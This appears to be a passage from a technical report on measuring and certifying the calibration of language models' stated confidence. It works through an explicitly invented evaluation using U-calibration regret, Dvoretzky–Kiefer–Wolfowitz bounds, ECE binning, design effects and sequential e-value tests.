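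None of the studies in the table reports a U-calibration error, a CDL or a cutoff calibration error, and published uses of U-calibration or CDL on language models are hard to find. Some recent work measures how much users lose from miscalibration. *Task-Aware Calibration* (2026) converts a model's free-text replies into outcomes that matter for a given task, then defines calibration error as the extra loss that miscalibration causes in that task. This resembles the calibration fixed decision loss defined in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*. The CDL is the worst case of that loss over all bounded tasks. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) cites another decision-theoretic measure, BAS.

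Researchers could calculate a U-calibration error from the data many of these studies already collected. For the event "my answer is right", they would need only the stated probabilities and a record of which answers were right. Calculating the error for the full distribution over four options would require the much larger samples described in the previous section.

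## A worked evaluation

Every number in this evaluation is invented. An evaluator draws 1,000 questions at random from a large bank of history questions. A model answers each one and states the probability that its answer is right, always as a multiple of 5%. It uses six of the 21 possible values. It gets 600 answers right, so the base rate is 0.6.

| Stated probability | Answers | Right | Share right | Regret per answer at this threshold | Upper limit, 1,000 answers | Upper limit, 10,000 answers |
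|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 150 | 30 | 20% | −0.045 | 0.049 | −0.015 |
| 45% | 150 | 54 | 36% | −0.102 | −0.008 | −0.072 |
| 55% | 200 | 100 | 50% | −0.182 | −0.088 | −0.152 |
| 65% | 200 | 150 | 75% | −0.182 | −0.088 | −0.152 |
| 75% | 200 | 172 | 86% | −0.082 | 0.012 | −0.052 |
| 85% | 100 | 94 | 94% | −0.018 | 0.076 | 0.012 |

The regrets come from the threshold formula given earlier. At a threshold of 75%, for example, 300 answers have forecasts at least that high, and 266 of them are right, so the regret is 2(0.75 × 300 − 266) = −82, or −0.082 per answer. Users with thresholds below 35% or above 85% make the same decisions as they would with the base rate, so their regret is zero. No user would have done better with the base rate on these 1,000 answers, so the measured U-calibration error is zero.

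### A limit that holds at every threshold

The evaluator may have drawn questions that happened to suit the model. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which gave the earlier sample sizes, bounds the effect of such luck. *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means* (2025) gives the two-sided form, in which the margin for a single share is √(ln(2/δ)/(2T)), or 0.043 for 1,000 answers and δ = 5%.

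For each of the four shares that determine regret (right and wrong answers above and below the threshold), only an error in one direction could make the model look too good. Reeve (2024), in *A short proof of the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz–Massart inequality*, proves that the chance of a one-sided error above e is at most exp(−2Te²), without the restriction on the failure probability in Pascal Massart's 1990 proof. Dividing the 5% equally among the four shares gives

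e = √(ln(4/0.05)/(2T)),

which is 0.047 for 1,000 answers. By the earlier argument, the regret at any threshold is then off by at most 2e, and the regret under any bounded proper loss by at most 4e.

| Tolerance at 95% confidence | 1,000 answers | 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| V-shaped loss, any threshold (2e) | 0.094 | 0.030 |
| Any bounded proper loss (4e) | 0.187 | 0.059 |

The measured error can't be below zero, so this method can't certify an error smaller than 0.187 with 1,000 answers or 0.059 with 10,000. The larger test is much more useful, because a loss of 0.187 per answer is large on a scale from −1 to 1. Kleinberg and colleagues show that the smaller tolerance of 2e is enough, and the factor of 2 between the two rows disappears, if the outcome never changes a user's loss from a given action by more than 1.

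The last two columns of the first table add 2e to the measured regrets. With 1,000 answers, the resulting limits are negative for thresholds from 45% to 65%, so the evaluator can be confident that users with these thresholds gain from the forecasts. Reeve also gives a bound for small shares, which with 1,000 answers is about 40% tighter for a share known to be at most 10%.

If the evaluator needs a limit only on the worst loss, the tolerance falls to 0.155 for 1,000 answers and 0.049 for 10,000. The loss with the highest regret over the whole question bank doesn't depend on which questions the evaluator draws. Its regret on the sample can't exceed the largest regret on the sample, so the bound for a single loss fixed in advance is enough.

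### The same answers fail a calibration test

The model's forecasts are all too close to 50%. Answers marked "75%" are right 86% of the time, and those marked "35%" are right 20% of the time. The weighted average gap, or ECE, is 0.097.

With these group sizes, a calibrated model would have an average ECE of about 0.028 by chance alone, and an ECE above about 0.043 in 5% of tests. A chi-squared test divides each group's squared error by the variance expected by chance and adds up the results, which gives 49.8 here. A calibrated model would exceed 12.6 in 5% of tests and 49.8 in about five tests in a billion.

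The model therefore has no measured regret under any bounded proper loss, but it is clearly miscalibrated. The miscalibration still hurts a user with a threshold of 80%, who would have gained 24 more by betting for the 200 answers marked "75%" instead of against them.

To show that the model is nearly calibrated, the evaluator needs an upper limit on the true ECE. Failing to reject calibration would not have been enough. The direction of each group's true gap, up or down, doesn't depend on the sample, so the evaluator can apply Hoeffding's inequality to that one pattern of directions. This puts the limit at the measured ECE plus √(2 ln(1/δ)/T), which here is 0.097 + 0.077 = 0.174. A perfectly calibrated model that used all 21 values equally often would have an average limit of about 0.12 with 1,000 answers and 0.04 with 10,000. These limits are above zero mostly because of chance gaps within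 the groups and the allowance for an unlucky sample.

### Forecasts that never repeat

Suppose the evaluator instead reads token-level probabilities that differ from the written percentages only in the later decimal places, and no two forecasts are equal. The regrets and their tolerances hardly change, because regret depends only on which forecasts lie above or below each threshold.

The ECE, however, now depends on the bins:

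- One bin for all the answers gives 0.005, because the average forecast is 59.5% and 60% of the answers are right.
- Rounding to the nearest 5% gives 0.097 again.
- A separate bin for each answer gives 0.40.

An evaluator who chose the bins after seeing the results could therefore report almost any verdict. The evaluator has to fix the binning rule beforehand, for example "round to the nearest 5%". As with any binned measure, the result applies only to users who round the same way.

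The cutoff calibration error is the largest total error over any interval of forecasts, so it doesn't require choosing bins. To compute it, the evaluator sorts the answers by forecast and keeps a running total of outcome minus forecast. In the example, the total falls from 0 to −46 and then rises to 5. The distance from its lowest to its highest point is 51, so the cutoff error is 0.051. Rossellini and colleagues note that this estimate is closely related to a 2022 proposal by Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues.

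For a calibrated model, the running total behaves like a random walk whose final value has a variance of Σ p(1 − p), which is 216.5 here, and a standard deviation of 14.7. The distance between the walk's highest and lowest points exceeds 2.5 standard deviations in about 5% of tests, so the critical value is about 37. The model also fails this test, which uses no bins.

Certifying a small cutoff error takes more data. Rossellini and colleagues' guarantee has a tolerance of 0.71 for 1,000 answers, which is too large to be useful. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality gives a smaller tolerance. If the share of answers and the share of right answers below each forecast are both within e of their true values, the average outcome and average forecast counted over any interval are each off by at most 2e. The tolerance is then 4e, which is 0.187 for 1,000 answers and 0.059 for 10,000.

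### Four options

Now suppose each question has four options and the model gives a probability for each. There are 1,771 possible forecasts if the probabilities are in steps of 5%, and 286 if they are in steps of 10%. The table shows how many questions the evaluator needs.

| What the evaluator tests | Tolerance 0.2 | Tolerance 0.06 |
|---|---|---|
| "The chosen answer is right", all users | 900 | 9,700 |
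| All four options, users with two actions, 5% steps | 5,400 | 60,000 |
| All four options, all users, 10% steps | 114,000 | 1.3 million |
| All four options, all users, 5% steps | 708,000 | 7.9 million |

The last two rows use the earlier formula, 4NK/ε², which bounds the average error. Requiring 95% confidence would raise those numbers by at most about 15%. For a model that used only 50 of the possible forecasts, the number would be much smaller, about 20,000 at a tolerance of 0.2.

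Testing only whether the chosen answer is right reduces the problem to two outcomes. The certificate covers users who rely on the chosen answer or ignore it, but it leaves the other three probabilities unchecked, so it doesn't cover a student who uses the forecast to rule out two options and then thinks about the remaining two. Testing each option separately wouldn't solve this, because the forecasts in the earlier example with nine epochs passed all such tests and still misled some users.

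The row for users with two actions covers all four probabilities. Such a user takes one action for forecasts on one side of a flat plane and the other action for the rest. A plane can divide 1,771 points in at most about 1.8 billion ways. For each division, the regret is linear in the four differences between the actions' payoffs, so the evaluator has to cover only the 16 combinations of their extreme values. That makes about 30 billion cases, but the required sample grows only with their logarithm:

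8 ln(30 billion/0.05)/ε².

This certificate doesn't cover a user who can accept an answer, check it or discard it, because with four outcomes such a user's regret isn't always a sum of the regrets of users with two actions. Moving from 5% to 10% steps extends the certificate to users with any number of actions, as long as they round the forecasts first.

### When answers are not independent

The calculations so far treat the 1,000 answers as independent draws. If the evaluator had drawn 100 passages and asked ten questions about each, a passage that the model misunderstood could produce several errors at once. Survey statisticians allow for this with the design effect,

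1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of answers in each group and ρ is the correlation between two answers in the same group. Dividing the number of answers by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

| How the evaluator got 1,000 answers | m | ρ | Design effect | Effective sample size | Tolerance, all bounded proper losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate questions | 1 | – | 1 | 1,000 | 0.19 |
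| Ten questions on each of 100 passages | 10 | 0.2 | 2.8 | 357 | 0.31 |
| 200 questions, each asked five times | 5 | 0.9 | 4.6 | 217 | 0.40 |
| 40 forecasts of each of 25 events | 40 | 1 | 40 | 25 | 1.18 |

Asking the same question again mostly measures how much the model's replies vary, and adds little information about other questions. Forecasts of one event on 40 different days share the same outcome, so if an election has a surprising result, every forecast that favoured the loser is wrong.

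Dependence also affects the calibration test. A common rough correction is to divide the chi-squared total of 49.8 by the design effect. With ten questions per passage, the total falls to 17.8, which exceeds the threshold of 12.6, so the model still fails. With five repeats of each question, it falls to 10.8, and the evaluator can no longer reject calibration.

These corrections are approximate. The relevant ρ is the correlation between the quantities being averaged, and it can differ between thresholds. A stricter method treats each passage as one observation and uses its average regret. For 100 independently drawn passages with the same number of questions each, the bound for the worst loss gives a tolerance of 0.49, whatever the correlation within passages.

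### Checking results as they arrive

An evaluator may also look at the results during the test and stop once they seem clear, but ordinary confidence levels assume the sample size doesn't depend on the results. Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance*, simulated comparisons of two forecasters with 600 outcomes. When they also checked after 150, 300 and 450 outcomes and stopped at the first significant difference, a t-test with a nominal error rate of 5% wrongly rejected the null hypothesis 12% of the time.

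Planning the looks in advance is often the simplest remedy. With five planned looks, the evaluator can allow each a 1% chance of error, which raises the tolerance for 1,000 answers from 0.187 to 0.219.

Henzi and Ziegel use e-values to allow for unplanned checks of the results. An e-value is a non-negative number calculated from the data, and its expected value is at most 1 if the hypothesis is true. It can be read as the result of betting 1 unit against the hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true and the bettor reinvests everything after each outcome, the capital has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The evaluator can therefore check after every answer and reject the hypothesis as soon as the capital reaches 20.

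Suppose the bettor in the invented evaluation thinks that answers marked "75%" are right 85% of the time. A right answer multiplies the capital by 0.85/0.75 = 1.13, and a wrong one by 0.15/0.25 = 0.6. If the stated 75% is correct, the average multiplier is exactly 1. With 172 right answers and 28 wrong ones, the capital grows from 1 to about 1,370. At the same rate, it would typically reach 20 after about 83 answers. The bettor may change the 85% as results come in, but must choose it before seeing the next outcome.

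Henzi and Ziegel show that this bet also tests whether 75% is at least as good a forecast as 85% under every proper scoring rule. This is true exactly when the real probability is 75% or lower. Being able to stop at any time lowers the test's power, and their e-values detected real differences less often than a t-test with a fixed sample size.

Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration*, apply e-values to forecasts of numerical quantities such as temperature. For a calibrated forecaster, the outcome falls below the stated 10% quantile 10% of the time, and the same holds for every other quantile. In their example, a forecaster plans to check a year of daily forecasts. A strong bias in the first six months might reverse in the next six, so a single check at the end of the year could miss both. A running e-value can detect the first bias when it occurs.

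When outcomes arrive late, the test needs a higher threshold because the bettor can't withdraw bets that are still waiting for a result. For forecasts that resolve k steps later, *Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts* (2023) rejects calibration only once the e-value reaches 2.718 × ln(k)/α, where α is the permitted error rate. For k = 5 and α = 5%, the threshold is about 87 instead of 20.

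*Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (Choe and Ramdas, 2021) estimates how much better one forecaster is than another. It uses a confidence sequence, which is a series of intervals, one after each outcome. With 95% probability, every interval contains the true average score difference up to that point. The outcomes don't have to be independent. However, the intervals apply only to the questions the forecasters faced, so a claim about a wider question bank still needs random sampling.

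The evaluator could use this method to compare the model with a constant forecast of 60%, if the constant was chosen beforehand. The model's average Brier loss is lower by 0.054. For score differences between −1 and 1, Choe and Ramdas's simplest formula gives a margin of about ±0.096 after 1,000 answers, compared with ±0.086 for a fixed sample size, so the interval still includes zero. After 10,000 answers the margin could be ±0.030, which would be small enough to show that the model is better. Their main method also uses the observed variance and often gives narrower intervals.

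Choe and Ramdas point out that Henzi and Ziegel test the hypothesis that one forecaster is at least as good as its rival at every time step. Rejecting it shows only that the rival was better at one or more steps, whereas a confidence sequence shows which forecaster was better on average. When Choe and Ramdas compared baseball forecasts, the betting odds had a clear average advantage over the website FiveThirtyEight only after about 10,000 games.

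Neither method covers every threshold in the regret calculation. *Sequential estimation of quantiles with applications to A/B-testing and best-arm identification* (2019) gives a version of the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality that holds simultaneously at all thresholds and sample sizes, for independent draws from one population. Applying it to the four shares gives a tolerance of about 0.36 after 1,000 answers and 0.12 after 10,000, for all bounded proper losses. These are about twice the fixed-sample tolerances, so checking results as often as one likes takes roughly four times as many answers for the same tolerance.

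### What to report

The evaluator should publish the ECE of 0.097 alongside the regret certificate, so that nobody reads the certificate as evidence of calibration. A complete statement of the certificate for the invented model would include the following:

- **Event:** the model's answer is right, with the probability taken from the percentage it writes.
- **Number of outcomes:** K = 2.
- **Losses:** all proper losses between −1 and 1, for users who take the percentages at face value.
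- **Error and tolerance:** a measured U-calibration error of 0 and a tolerance of 0.187 per answer.
- **Confidence:** 95%, for a sample size fixed in advance and a single look at the results.
- **Independent forecasts:** 1,000, from separate questions asked once each. For grouped questions, the evaluator should give the number of groups, the correlation and the effective sample size.
- **Population:** questions from this history bank, put to this version of the model with this prompt. A different subject, prompt or model version needs a new test.
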